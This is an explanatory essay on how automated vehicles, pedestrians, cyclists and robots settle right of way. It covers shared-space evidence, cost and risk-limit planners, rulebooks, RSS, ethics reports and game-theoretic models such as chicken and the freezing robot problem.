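Shared space, an approach to street design associated with the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, deliberately leaves priority unclear. Designers remove curbs, signs, markings and traffic lights. Monderman argued that drivers who are unsure who has the right of way slow down and seek eye contact. Several schemes had fewer recorded accidents or casualties afterward:

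| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A junction in Drachten, the Netherlands | 36 accidents in four years | 2 in two years |
| Kensington High Street, London | 71 casualties | 40 over a similar period |
| A junction in Poynton, England | 4 to 7 serious incidents a year | 1 minor-injury accident in three years |

The drops in accidents in Drachten and Poynton are too large to be chance alone, but they do not show that unclear priority caused them. Towns tend to rebuild junctions after bad years, and accident numbers often fall after a bad year anyway. The projects also changed several things at once. Drachten's best-known scheme, for example, replaced traffic lights with a square that has a roundabout and pedestrian crossings.

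Other evidence suggests that unclear priority favors the stronger party when traffic is heavy. Moody and Melia studied a shared-space scheme in Ashford, England, in 2011 and found that pedestrians were more likely to give way to vehicles than the other way round. Most people, especially women and older people, found the street intimidating and preferred the old layout. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory found that adults mingled with traffic at flows below 90 vehicles an hour, but at 110 they treated the street as a conventional road. Both flows are far below those in Islam and colleagues' simulation, where the quietest intersection had 789 vehicles an hour.

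Organizations of blind people object that shared space relies on eye contact with drivers, which their members cannot make. Removing the curb also takes away the edge that a cane or guide dog follows. More than 30 disability organizations supported the British charity Guide Dogs in its campaign against shared streets. In a 2015 survey by Lord Holmes, a blind member of the House of Lords, 63% of respondents reported bad experiences of shared space and 35% said they avoided it. In 2018 the British government told local authorities to halt new schemes.

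Casualties also fall when the people most at risk avoid the street, even if it is no safer for them. A fair comparison would count how many people of each kind still cross. Some cities in New Zealand keep a strip along the buildings free of vehicles and obstacles, which gives blind people a safe route along the street but doesn't settle who goes first when they cross it.

### When conventions clash

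Rules and habits determine who crosses first only among agents that share them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues use driving as a case study of poor coordination between agents trained under different conventions. An agent can drive well by the conventions it learned and still endanger agents that learned different ones.

Two cars can get stuck or collide at an unregulated intersection even if both follow the priority rules they learned, because those rules may differ. Suppose car A learned to drive where the vehicle on the right goes first, as in the United States, and car B where the vehicle on the left does, as in Japan. They arrive at the same time, at right angles. If B is on A's right, A waits because B is on its right, and B waits because A is on its left. If B is on A's left, each has priority under its own rule, so both go.

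Testing each model among copies of itself would not reveal this problem, because copies share a convention. A developer would have to test the car with agents trained elsewhere, or program it to check that the other agent is yielding before crossing. Gregoire and colleagues' braking rule would help if each car applied it to any agent whose convention it did not know. Both cars would then wait, and one would have to move off slowly enough that it could stop again.

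When different kinds of agents meet and nothing else settles the order, the more vulnerable one could go first. A truck without information about a cyclist's convention can stop and let the cyclist cross, since stopping needlessly wastes a few seconds and wrongly going first could kill someone. This works without any messages, as long as the truck recognizes the cyclist in time and the cyclist can tell that it has stopped.

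## Writing unequal harm into costs and limits

A truck that stopped for every cyclist in sight would make little progress, so a planner needs a rule for how much delay a given risk justifies. That rule should depend on who might be hit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is approaching a pedestrian who may step into the road, and its planner has three options.

| | Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Delay |
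|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.050% | 0 s |
| Slow down | 0.010% | 2 s |
| Stop and wait | 0.001% | 8 s |

### A heavier penalty for hitting a person

The simplest method gives each option a cost and picks the cheapest:

cost = w × p + c × T.

Here p is the probability of a collision, T the delay in seconds, c the cost of one second of delay and w a penalty that depends on who is hit. A fuller version multiplies w by the severity of the collision, taken from an injury curve. If yielding would remove the risk entirely, the car should yield whenever p is above

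p* = c × T / w.

Suppose a car's planner assigns a penalty of 1 point to each second of delay, 10,000 points to hitting a pedestrian and 1,000 to hitting a delivery robot. If yielding takes five seconds, the car yields to the pedestrian when the probability of a collision is above 0.05%, and to the robot when it is above 0.5%. Doubling the penalty for hitting a pedestrian halves the first threshold to 0.025%. If yielding then took ten seconds instead of five, that threshold would return to 0.05%.

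SHRED, a method for training vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, doubles the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The effect of doubling it depends on the other costs, because only the ratio of w to c matters. In the three-option example, with a weight of 10,000, slowing down costs 3 points, keeping going costs 5 and stopping costs 8.1, so the car slows down. It still slows down at a weight of 20,000, and would stop only at a weight above about 67,000.

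Any finite weight on collisions trades injury against delay. A weight of 10,000 makes one collision with a pedestrian equal to 10,000 seconds of delay, which is less than three hours. Suppose yielding would delay the car by five seconds, and the probability of a collision if it doesn't yield is just under 0.05%. The car would then never yield, and over a million such encounters it would hit almost 500 people. At 50 km/h, about 275 of them would be seriously injured. Doubling the weight would prevent these collisions, but the car would still hit up to 250 people in a million encounters where the probability is just below the new threshold of 0.025%.

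The way a designer counts delay can also undo the protection, by letting the vehicle that could do the most harm take the greatest risks. If c covers the time of everyone on board, a bus with 40 people would yield to the pedestrian only when the risk exceeds 2%, whereas a car with one person would yield above 0.05%.

### Limits for each pair of types

A designer can keep delay out of the comparison by limiting the risk instead. The planner then picks the fastest option for which

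p_AB ≤ ε_AB,

where the limit ε_AB depends on the types of agents A and B. If the limit is 0.02% between cars and pedestrians and 1% between cars and robots, the car in the example slows down for a pedestrian but keeps going for a robot with the same chance of being hit. The length of the delay no longer matters. But the planner also ignores any difference in risk below the limit, so it would not stop for the pedestrian even if stopping took only half a second longer than slowing down.

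A margin can also account for unequal harm by adding distance between agents. If agents A and B are modeled as discs of radius r_A and r_B, their centers have to stay at least r_A + r_B + m_AB apart, where the margin m_AB is larger if one of them is a person. A car 1.8 m wide that keeps 1.5 m from people can pass one person at the edge of a 3.5 m lane. With a person on each side, it would need 4.8 m and would have to wait, whereas with a robot on each side and a margin of 0.5 m, it would need only 2.8 m. Five types of agent make 15 different pairs, counting pairs of the same type, and each pair needs its own margin or limit.

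Strict limits can stop all movement. Suppose a person at the curb steps out without looking once in every ten hours of standing there, or 36,000 seconds. The car hits anyone who steps out within its stopping distance. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car traveling at v meters per second takes 0.1 + v/16 seconds to cover that distance. The probability of a collision is therefore (0.1 + v/16)/36,000, which gives these maximum speeds:

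| Limit on the chance of a collision, per person passed | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 | 63 km/h |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 km/h |
| 1 in 300,000 | 1 km/h |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | The car cannot pass |

In the last row, the car may not even creep forward, although contact at that speed would rarely injure anyone. A limit on expected harm would let it move. A limit on total risk is harder to meet in a crowd. If ten people stand at the curb and the total may not exceed 1 in 100,000, each person's limit is 1 in 1,000,000 and the car again cannot move.

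Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) respond to it by accepting some residual risk. Their planner has a "maximum acceptable risk", which it may exceed only if every available option does. This leaves the planner an option in an emergency, but it does not free a car that is waiting at a busy crossing. Standing still usually meets the limit, so if moving does not, the car has to keep waiting.

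### Ranking the rules

Another way to stop comfort from outweighing injury is to rank the planner's aims. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how much it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

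If all the rules form a single list, the top rule decides and each later rule matters only when those above it tie, as in alphabetical order. With human safety at the top and comfort at the bottom, no improvement in comfort can make up for a worse safety score. Censi and colleagues consider every other ranking open to discussion, and want public regulation to settle those that concern safety and liability. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

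The method always produces a choice, because it treats no outcome as infeasible and picks the least bad one. For that choice to be sensible, each rule needs a score that reflects how badly the car breaks it. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h removes 36% of a car's kinetic energy, so the method favors braking even if a collision is certain. A rule against damaging delivery robots could go at the bottom of the list, where it would break ties without overturning any existing preference.

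Ranking works less well when every option carries some risk. In Censi and colleagues' examples, a path either leads to a collision or does not, so several paths can tie by avoiding one, and lower rules then choose between them. Collision probabilities almost never tie, so lower rules would rarely affect the choice. In the three-option example, a ranking based on the chance of a collision selects "stop and wait", even if the wait would last an hour.

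One solution is to score only the risk above a threshold:

score = max(0, p − ε).

Censi and colleagues use a score of this form for clearance from obstacles. If the threshold ε is 0.02%, slowing down and stopping both score zero, so a lower-priority rule that favors progress selects slowing down. If every option exceeds the threshold, the planner picks the one that exceeds it least. The designer has to choose ε, and the planner can still trade risk for progress below it.

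The order of the rules matters too. In one experiment, two vehicles, one in each lane, appeared about 12 m in front of a car traveling at 9.5 m/s and moved toward it at 1 m/s. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², too little to avoid a collision. When the planner counted all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When the planner ranked collisions that were the car's fault above those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Ranking fault above harm therefore led to a faster impact, which would be a poor choice if the party at fault were a pedestrian.

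### Safe distances and stated assumptions

All these methods need a probability or a predicted outcome, and both are hard to get right. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) relies instead on explicit assumptions about what other road users might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. When one vehicle follows another, the smallest safe gap is

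d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles. The formula assumes that the front vehicle brakes no harder than b_max. Meanwhile the rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a during its response time, ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder.

With a response time of half a second, the standard car following an identical one at 50 km/h needs a gap of 11 m. Islam and colleagues' loaded truck needs 21 m behind the same car, because it brakes half as hard. This difference comes entirely from dynamics, and the formula includes neither mass nor the chance of injury.

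The formula can also fail for unlike vehicles, because its proof assumes that the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear one does. When the standard car follows the truck, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But if the truck braked while the car was still accelerating, the car would need a 3 m gap to avoid hitting it.

Where two routes cross, a vehicle without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other vehicle's path. If neither route has priority, both vehicles have to brake when the situation becomes dangerous. This prevents a collision but does not settle who goes next, which is the main question at an unregulated intersection. Even a vehicle with priority has to brake for someone already in its way if it has room, since right of way "is given, not taken". It must also avoid a collision that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

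Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the model to pedestrians by changing the parameters and setting priority by type of road. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority. Someone standing in the road might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate, covering 50 cm. A car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of radius 50 cm around that person. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m, although its stated parameters give only about 5 m.

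At a crossing with signals, a car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, so it can approach at normal speed. An injury-based planner might slow down anyway, because a collision hurts the pedestrian just as badly whoever is to blame.

The assumptions also determine how cautiously a car drives. If b_max were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. If b_max is too low, a vehicle that brakes harder than expected can cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to verify that RSS prevents collisions if these assumptions hold, but only for motion along the road, not for crossing paths.

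IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behavior that developers of safety models have to consider. According to IEEE (2026), its working group published an amendment, 2846a, in May 2026 that covers additional scenarios and road users. A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives guidance on applying the assumptions and finding suitable values for them (IEEE, 2025). IEEE warns that following this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A planner can use the assumptions to predict how fast a child might run into the road, but they don't specify how much delay the planner should accept to protect the child.

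### Distributing risk among road users

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner also divides the remaining risk among road users. It generates many possible paths for the car, and a neural network predicts where other road users might go. For each path, the planner calculates each person's expected harm at each moment and takes the highest value as that person's risk.

The harm model starts with a road user's change of speed, which is again the closing speed times the other party's share of the total mass. For road users moving at speeds v_A and v_B, with an angle α between their directions of travel, the closing speed is

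√(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α).

If a car at 50 km/h hits a cyclist crossing at right angles at 15 km/h, the closing speed is 52 km/h, and the cyclist's velocity changes by nearly that much.

An injury curve then turns the change of speed into a harm value between 0 and 1, which is the probability of a serious injury. The curve has the same mathematical form as Monfort and Mueller's, with a term for the part of the vehicle that is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for protected and unprotected road users to American crash data. Damage to a delivery robot adds nothing to this value, so the planner would steer around a robot only if hitting it could injure the people in the car, or if another part of the planner prevented the collision.

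Three principles determine how the planner weighs people's risks. The Bayes principle minimizes the average risk. For a given group of people, this is the same as minimizing the total risk. The equality principle minimizes the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The maximin principle, named after an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, minimizes the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm is.

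Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist near a crossing while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The risks below are invented.

| | Cyclist's risk | Car occupant's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.50% | 0.01% | 0.255% | 0.49% |
| Move over a little | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.150% | 0.10% |
| Move over a long way | 0.05% | 0.60% | 0.325% | 0.55% |

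A planner that protected only the car's occupant would pass close to the cyclist. Under either the Bayes or the equality principle, the car would move over a little. The maximum acceptable risk might rule out all three options and keep the car behind the cyclist, as in one of Geisslinger and colleagues' illustrations.

Each principle gives bad results on its own. The Bayes principle can leave one person with a very high risk if the average is low. Under the equality principle, a risk of 0.4% for both people is better than risks of 0.1% and 0.3%, even though it is worse for both. Under the maximin principle, a near-certain severe injury is better than a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly worse one. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore combine the three in a weighted sum and add costs for comfort and travel time.

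Averaging risk over everyone nearby can let the planner accept more risk to one pedestrian when more people are standing safely nearby. If only that pedestrian is at risk, the Bayes cost is half the pedestrian's risk when the calculation includes two people, and a twentieth when it includes twenty. The equality cost also shrinks by a factor of ten, while the cost of delay stays the same. The maximin term and the maximum acceptable risk limit this effect but don't remove it.

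A fourth principle, responsibility, gives less weight to a person's risk if that person helped to create it. The term does not refer here to a share of the avoiding motion. The principle lowers the weight for a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule and for a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead. It also lowers the weight slightly for every motorized road user, based on mass, because heavy vehicles bring more risk into traffic.

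No person's discount may reach 100%, since the planner would then ignore their risk. But the formula as first posted averages the risks but only adds up the discounts. With ten road users, any discount above 10% would outweigh that person's risk in the average, and the planner could favor trajectories that endanger them. A later version fixes this by also dividing the discounts by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the discount can be unfair, because a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

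The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, rural roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They gave all the principles they tested equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. For each group of road users, they looked at the 100 highest risks:

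| | Ethical planner compared with the selfish one |
|---|---|
| The automated car | Similar risk, slightly higher |
| All other road users | Significantly lower risk |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Significantly lower risk, with a reduction larger than the car's increase |

Both planners that considered risk reduced it for every group compared with the standard planner, but vulnerable road users still faced a higher risk than the car did.

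These results show that the planner does what its designers intended, but they are weak evidence that it would reduce injuries. The researchers measured risk with the same model the planner used to minimize it. In the simulated collisions, the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of collisions and partly to errors in the risk model. The researchers also could not test the responsibility principle, because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

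They left the final weights open because they think society should choose them. Geisslinger has since created an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, which uses nine either-or questions to calculate each participant's preferred weights. The choice of participants matters, because people who mostly drive may want different weights from people who mostly walk.

### Shifting risk from pedestrians to occupants

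A planner that protects pedestrians better may leave the people in the car slightly less safe. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a study that found passengers have an incentive to choose automated cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. This gives manufacturers a reason to build planners that favor passengers, even if that causes more injuries overall.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, recommends that manufacturers reduce large differences in harm between types of road user, after accounting for how much time each type spends on the road. For example, a car could give cyclists more space, even if this left less for others. The report's two main conditions for such redistribution are that the car can reliably recognize the people it is meant to protect, and that the total harm to any other group does not rise above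 its current level.

The comparison is with conventional driving, not with the safest car a manufacturer could build for its occupants. In the following invented example, occupants and cyclists spend the same amount of time on the road.

| | Injured occupants | Injured cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Planner that favors occupants | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Planner that shifts some risk to occupants | 5 | 3 | 8 |
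| Planner that puts cyclists first at any cost | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The expert group's conditions permit the third planner, although it injures one more occupant than the second. They rule out the fourth, despite its lower total, because occupants would be worse off than with human drivers. Less congestion or pollution would not change this. The expert group also applies its safety requirement to each new model or software update, so a manufacturer could not offset a dangerous model with a safer one.

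Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibits offsetting victims against one another and says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others. It accepts programming that reduces the number of injuries if this lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The commission compares this with vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

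The disagreement depends largely on what "in equal measure" means. Compared with human drivers, the second planner prevents six injuries to occupants and two to cyclists, while the third prevents five and seven. If the phrase requires equal reductions, the commission would have to reject both planners, along with almost any other real safety improvement. A more workable reading is that everyone has to benefit, in which case both reports permit the third planner and reject the fourth.

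The German commission adds that people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not. This rule favors a pedestrian over the occupants of a car, but it is less clear for a cyclist, who creates some risk, or a child in the back seat, who did not choose to drive. The commission also says that protecting oneself does not automatically come second to protecting innocent people. These principles do not give a planner a single weight to use.

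Both reports are compatible with extra caution around certain people before a collision becomes unavoidable. The expert group suggests that cars could slow down and leave more space around young children, because their movements are harder to predict. The Ethics Commission's ban on distinctions based on age concerns unavoidable accidents, so a car could slow down early for a child without ranking the child's life above an adult's.

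The expert group treats a choice between victims as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. It considers the car's behavior acceptable by default if the car followed the report's principles throughout the events leading up to the choice and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. By that standard, choosing the least harmful option in the last second would not justify a collision if the car had approached a crowded crossing too fast.

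## When one side can count on the other to yield

Most of the planners described so far use a fixed probability that a pedestrian will step into the road. But people learn how cars behave, so more of them may step out in front of cars that always stop. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps predict when that will happen.

### Chicken with unequal losses

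In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A car and a pedestrian play a version of it when they approach a conflict point at the same time. Each can go or wait. The table gives each party's losses in seconds, using invented numbers. The loss from a collision is the delay that party would accept to avoid it.

| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
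| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian loses 1,000,000, car loses 100,000 | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 5 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 5, car loses 0 | Each loses 7 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which the pedestrian and the car each make a definite choice, and in both, one goes and the other waits. Both equilibria exist despite the unequal harm, but the harm affects how sure each side must be that the other will yield before it goes. If the car goes with probability q, the pedestrian loses 1,000,000 × q on average by going and 5q + 7(1 − q) by waiting, so going is better only if q is below about 7 in a million. The same calculation for the car gives a limit of 7 in 100,000, ten times as high.

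If one driver in 10,000 isn't looking, the pedestrian would lose 100 seconds on average by going. The pedestrian therefore waits and lets the driver go first, although almost every driver would have stopped.

If the pedestrian knows that an automated car always stops, q is zero and the pedestrian loses nothing by going. The pedestrian therefore goes every time, and the car loses five seconds each time. The pedestrian still goes even if the car fails to stop once in a million encounters, because the average loss from going is then only one second.

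The game also has a mixed equilibrium, though it is a poor description of how people cross roads. In it, each side goes just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going and yielding. Here the car would go 7 times in a million and the pedestrian 70 times in a million. The pedestrian would go more often despite having more to lose, because each side's rate depends on the other's loss.

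A delivery robot is in a weak position whatever its software does. If a pedestrian loses 100 seconds by being bumped by one, the pedestrian is better off walking in front of it unless the chance that it won't stop is above about 7%.

### Would pedestrians take over the street?

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses the game of chicken to argue that cautious automated cars would let pedestrians take over city streets. His summary of the article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians now usually give way even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, and it obeys the law, so people could cross at will. Cars in dense districts would then lose so much time that some trips would shift to walking and cycling. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a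 world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball says passengers would feel as if they were "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

The argument holds only if cars stop for pedestrians. The law often requires them to, and a manufacturer that accepts liability for collisions has a further reason to avoid any contact with pedestrians, according to the *Maclean's* article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*. But *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo taxis driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. The recordings come from one person and don't show how often the taxis fail to stop, but the duty to stop is unusually clear at a marked crosswalk.

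Pedestrians also have a physical reason for fear that software can't remove, because a car needs room to brake. Millard-Ball limits his claim to cases where the car has that room. At 50 km/h, the standard car needs 13.5 m to stop, including a delay of a tenth of a second, so it will hit someone who steps out 10 m ahead, however cautious its planner is. Pedestrians would therefore gain the most control on slow streets, where cars can stop in less distance.

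Pedestrians may not know which cars are automated, or whether a car has noticed them. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes a prediction in Millard-Ball's own paper that this doubt will make people wait while automated cars are still being introduced. With the invented losses above, and one human driver in 10,000 not looking, a pedestrian who couldn't tell the cars apart would keep waiting until about 93% of them were automated. But robotaxis with sensors on the roof are easy to recognize, and a pedestrian who could recognize an automated car would step in front of even the first one.

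Enforcement could deter people from crossing in front of cars that reliably yield. Millard-Ball mentions fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter policing of jaywalking as ways to keep traffic moving. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a fine in a game between a cyclist and an automated car at a pedestrian crossing. In the original game, the car scores more for stopping than for driving on, even when the cyclist waits, so it always stops and the cyclist rides across. They then added a 15-point fine for crossing in front of the car and changed several other scores. In the new game, the only equilibrium is for the cyclist to wait and the car to go.

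This reversal depended on a second change to the payoffs as well as the fine. Riding in front of a stopping car was originally worth 20 points to the cyclist and would still be worth 5 after the fine, more than the 3 points for waiting while the car also stopped. Michieli and Badia raised those 3 points to 15, on the grounds that waiting was now the correct behavior. Even then, waiting would be the better choice only if the police fined at least a third of the cyclists who crossed, which few police forces could manage.

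Pedestrians can also bring cars to a halt without trying to exploit them. If people arrive at random, one every ten seconds on average, and each takes ten seconds to cross, the road is clear of pedestrians 37% of the time. If one arrives every two seconds, it is clear less than 1% of the time, and a car that waits for a clear road hardly moves. Millard-Ball sees some benefit in this, since planners could respond by giving more streets to pedestrians and moving drop-off points to the edges of busy districts.

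### The freezing robot

The freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analyzed in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), can come from the way a robot predicts people as well as from strict risk limits. One cause is that uncertainty about a person's position grows with time. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within 7 m of their starting point after five seconds. If they start in the middle of a 14 m wide road and the planner avoids every place they might reach, the whole width of the road is blocked.

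Better prediction solves only part of the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can still freeze, or make a needlessly wide detour, when it knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. Suppose a robot 70 cm wide faces a row of people with gaps of 60 cm between them. If the planner assumes they will keep to their paths, it finds no way through, even though two of them would each shift 5 cm to let the robot pass.

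*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) avoids freezing by predicting where people will leave the robot stuck and steering around that area. In difficult indoor scenarios, it reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. But it needs room to steer, which a car in a narrow lane and a delivery robot on a fixed corridor lack.

The alternative is to model how people will react. A car that expects a pedestrian to slow down can start moving earlier, but a pedestrian who is looking at a phone won't slow down as expected. A policy trained through self-play can also learn to rely too much on others' cooperation.

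Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Recognize then Resolve*, measured how much such assumptions worsen crossings among vehicles. Their method uses each human driver's speed and distance to estimate whether the driver intends to rush or yield, then searches for a crossing order that fits those intentions. They compared it with other methods in 100 simulations per setting, counting a run as a success if every vehicle got through within 30 seconds without a collision.

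| | Success with 30% automated vehicles | Success with all vehicles automated |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate each driver's intention | 89% | 100% |
| Assume that everyone cooperates | 76% | 94% |
| First come, first served | 70% | 100% |

Reading intentions helped most where many drivers were human, though 11% of those runs still failed. The simulations had no pedestrians.

A car can act on a prediction that a pedestrian will yield without making the pedestrian's safety depend on it. At 10 km/h, the standard car stops within 0.8 m, so it can move toward the pedestrian's path, watch whether the pedestrian slows down, and still stop if they don't. At 30 km/h, the car has to be more than 5 m away when it sees the pedestrian yield.

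### Leaders, followers and levels of reasoning

Auctions and potential games can set the crossing order for vehicles that share information. Other game models try to reproduce how drivers settle the order without sharing information. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, make one vehicle in each pair the leader. Before both have entered the intersection, the leader is the vehicle closer to it. If they are equally close, the one on the right leads, and if that doesn't settle it, a vehicle going straight leads one that is turning.

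The follower considers the worst thing the leader could do in response to each of its options, and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The leader picks the action that is best for itself given the follower's cautious choice. With more than two vehicles, each one judges an action by its worst result against any one of the others. Li and colleagues simulated up to ten vehicles this way and reproduced situations from recorded traffic. They cite an earlier model in which vehicles could only stop or go, and almost half of its six-vehicle runs ended in deadlock.

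The leader-follower rules can still produce a loop. If four cars arrive at once from four directions, each leads one neighbor and follows another, so all four may wait. Applying the rules to pedestrians would create another problem. A car 10 m from the crossing would lead a pedestrian 12 m away and plan as if the pedestrian would take no risks, though a child might.

Level-k models allow drivers to differ in how far ahead they reason. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver responds to level-1 drivers. If level-0 drivers always keep going, level-1 drivers yield and level-2 drivers go, expecting others to yield. Two level-1 drivers then wait for each other, and two level-2 drivers may collide. Li and colleagues found that their leader-follower vehicles could resolve conflicts with level-k drivers. Testing against these drivers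 is better than running a simulation in which everyone uses the same model.

Few of these models include people outside vehicles. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2024) include them in *Where do Vulnerable Road Users Go at Automated Unsignalized Intersections?*, which uses a differential game. Each agent continuously adjusts its motion to reduce its own penalty, which rises when two agents would reach a conflict point at nearly the same time, when an agent departs from its preferred speed, and when it accelerates hard. Cars and bicycles share a steering model with different parameters, while pedestrians speed up or slow down along a line.

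In one of the four simulated scenarios, a car slows for a pedestrian and then continues its turn. Qin and colleagues describe the equilibrium as fair and free of conflict, but they report no collision rates, and their safety penalty depends on arrival times and has no term for injury. The calculation also gives the pedestrian a trajectory that best meets everyone's assumed objectives, but a real pedestrian has no reason to follow it exactly.

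### Sequential chicken

The sequential chicken model, developed by Charles Fox, Fanta Camara and colleagues, treats the game of chicken as a series of decisions. Two agents approach a conflict point along lines of squares, and on each turn both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, and arriving together brings a fixed penalty for a crash. The solution works backward from the last squares to the first. The chance of yielding on a given turn rises toward one half as the agents get closer, but there is always some chance that neither yields. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), Camara and colleagues fitted the model to laboratory experiments by estimating how much people valued avoiding a collision relative to saving time.

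In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran an experiment with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small automated car that carried one passenger and moved at no more than 0.2 m/s. To match its pace, the participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. The passenger could cut the power at any time.

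The participants yielded more often as they got closer, and the model matched this pattern well. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of the recorded moments of conflict. That figure is weak evidence of who would normally win, because the experimenter started the car closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, which pushes the result toward an even split.

The best fit put the penalty for a crash at only three seconds of lost time, though people would surely give up far more to avoid a real one. Soni and Fox suggest that participants were mainly trying not to get uncomfortably close to the car. They also had little reason to fear injury at that speed, with a passenger ready to stop the car. The experiment may therefore resemble an encounter with a slow delivery robot more than one with a car in traffic. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the participants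 involved later said they had been deliberately testing the passenger. They were exploiting a safeguard they trusted, as Millard-Ball predicted people would.

Sequential chicken prevents exploitation by making the car's refusal to yield a credible threat. Because a collision harms the pedestrian more than the car, even a small chance of refusal can be enough. With the losses in the first table, a car that deliberately failed to yield once in 100,000 encounters would give a pedestrian who stepped out an expected loss of ten seconds, enough to make waiting worthwhile. But the threat only works on people who know about it and respond to it. If a million people stepped out anyway, perhaps because they were too young to understand or hadn't seen the car, the car would deliberately hit ten of them.

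Soni and Fox propose that a car could threaten to invade someone's personal space instead of threatening to hit them. This is much less dangerous, provided the car can stop before hitting the person. The threat would still put the most pressure on people who find traffic frightening, and older people or wheelchair users might avoid the crossing.

### Reading and faking intent

A car could yield less often without threatening anyone if it could detect who intended to cross. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* gives Waymo's explanation for the behavior Fowler recorded, which is that the cars use signs of intent, such as forward motion, to distinguish people about to cross from people standing around.

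Fowler took one step off the curb, then stopped to see whether the car would yield. Cautious pedestrians often do this, but the car may treat the stop as a sign that they aren't crossing, and go first. A bolder person who kept walking would get priority, so this way of inferring intent puts cautious pedestrians at a disadvantage.

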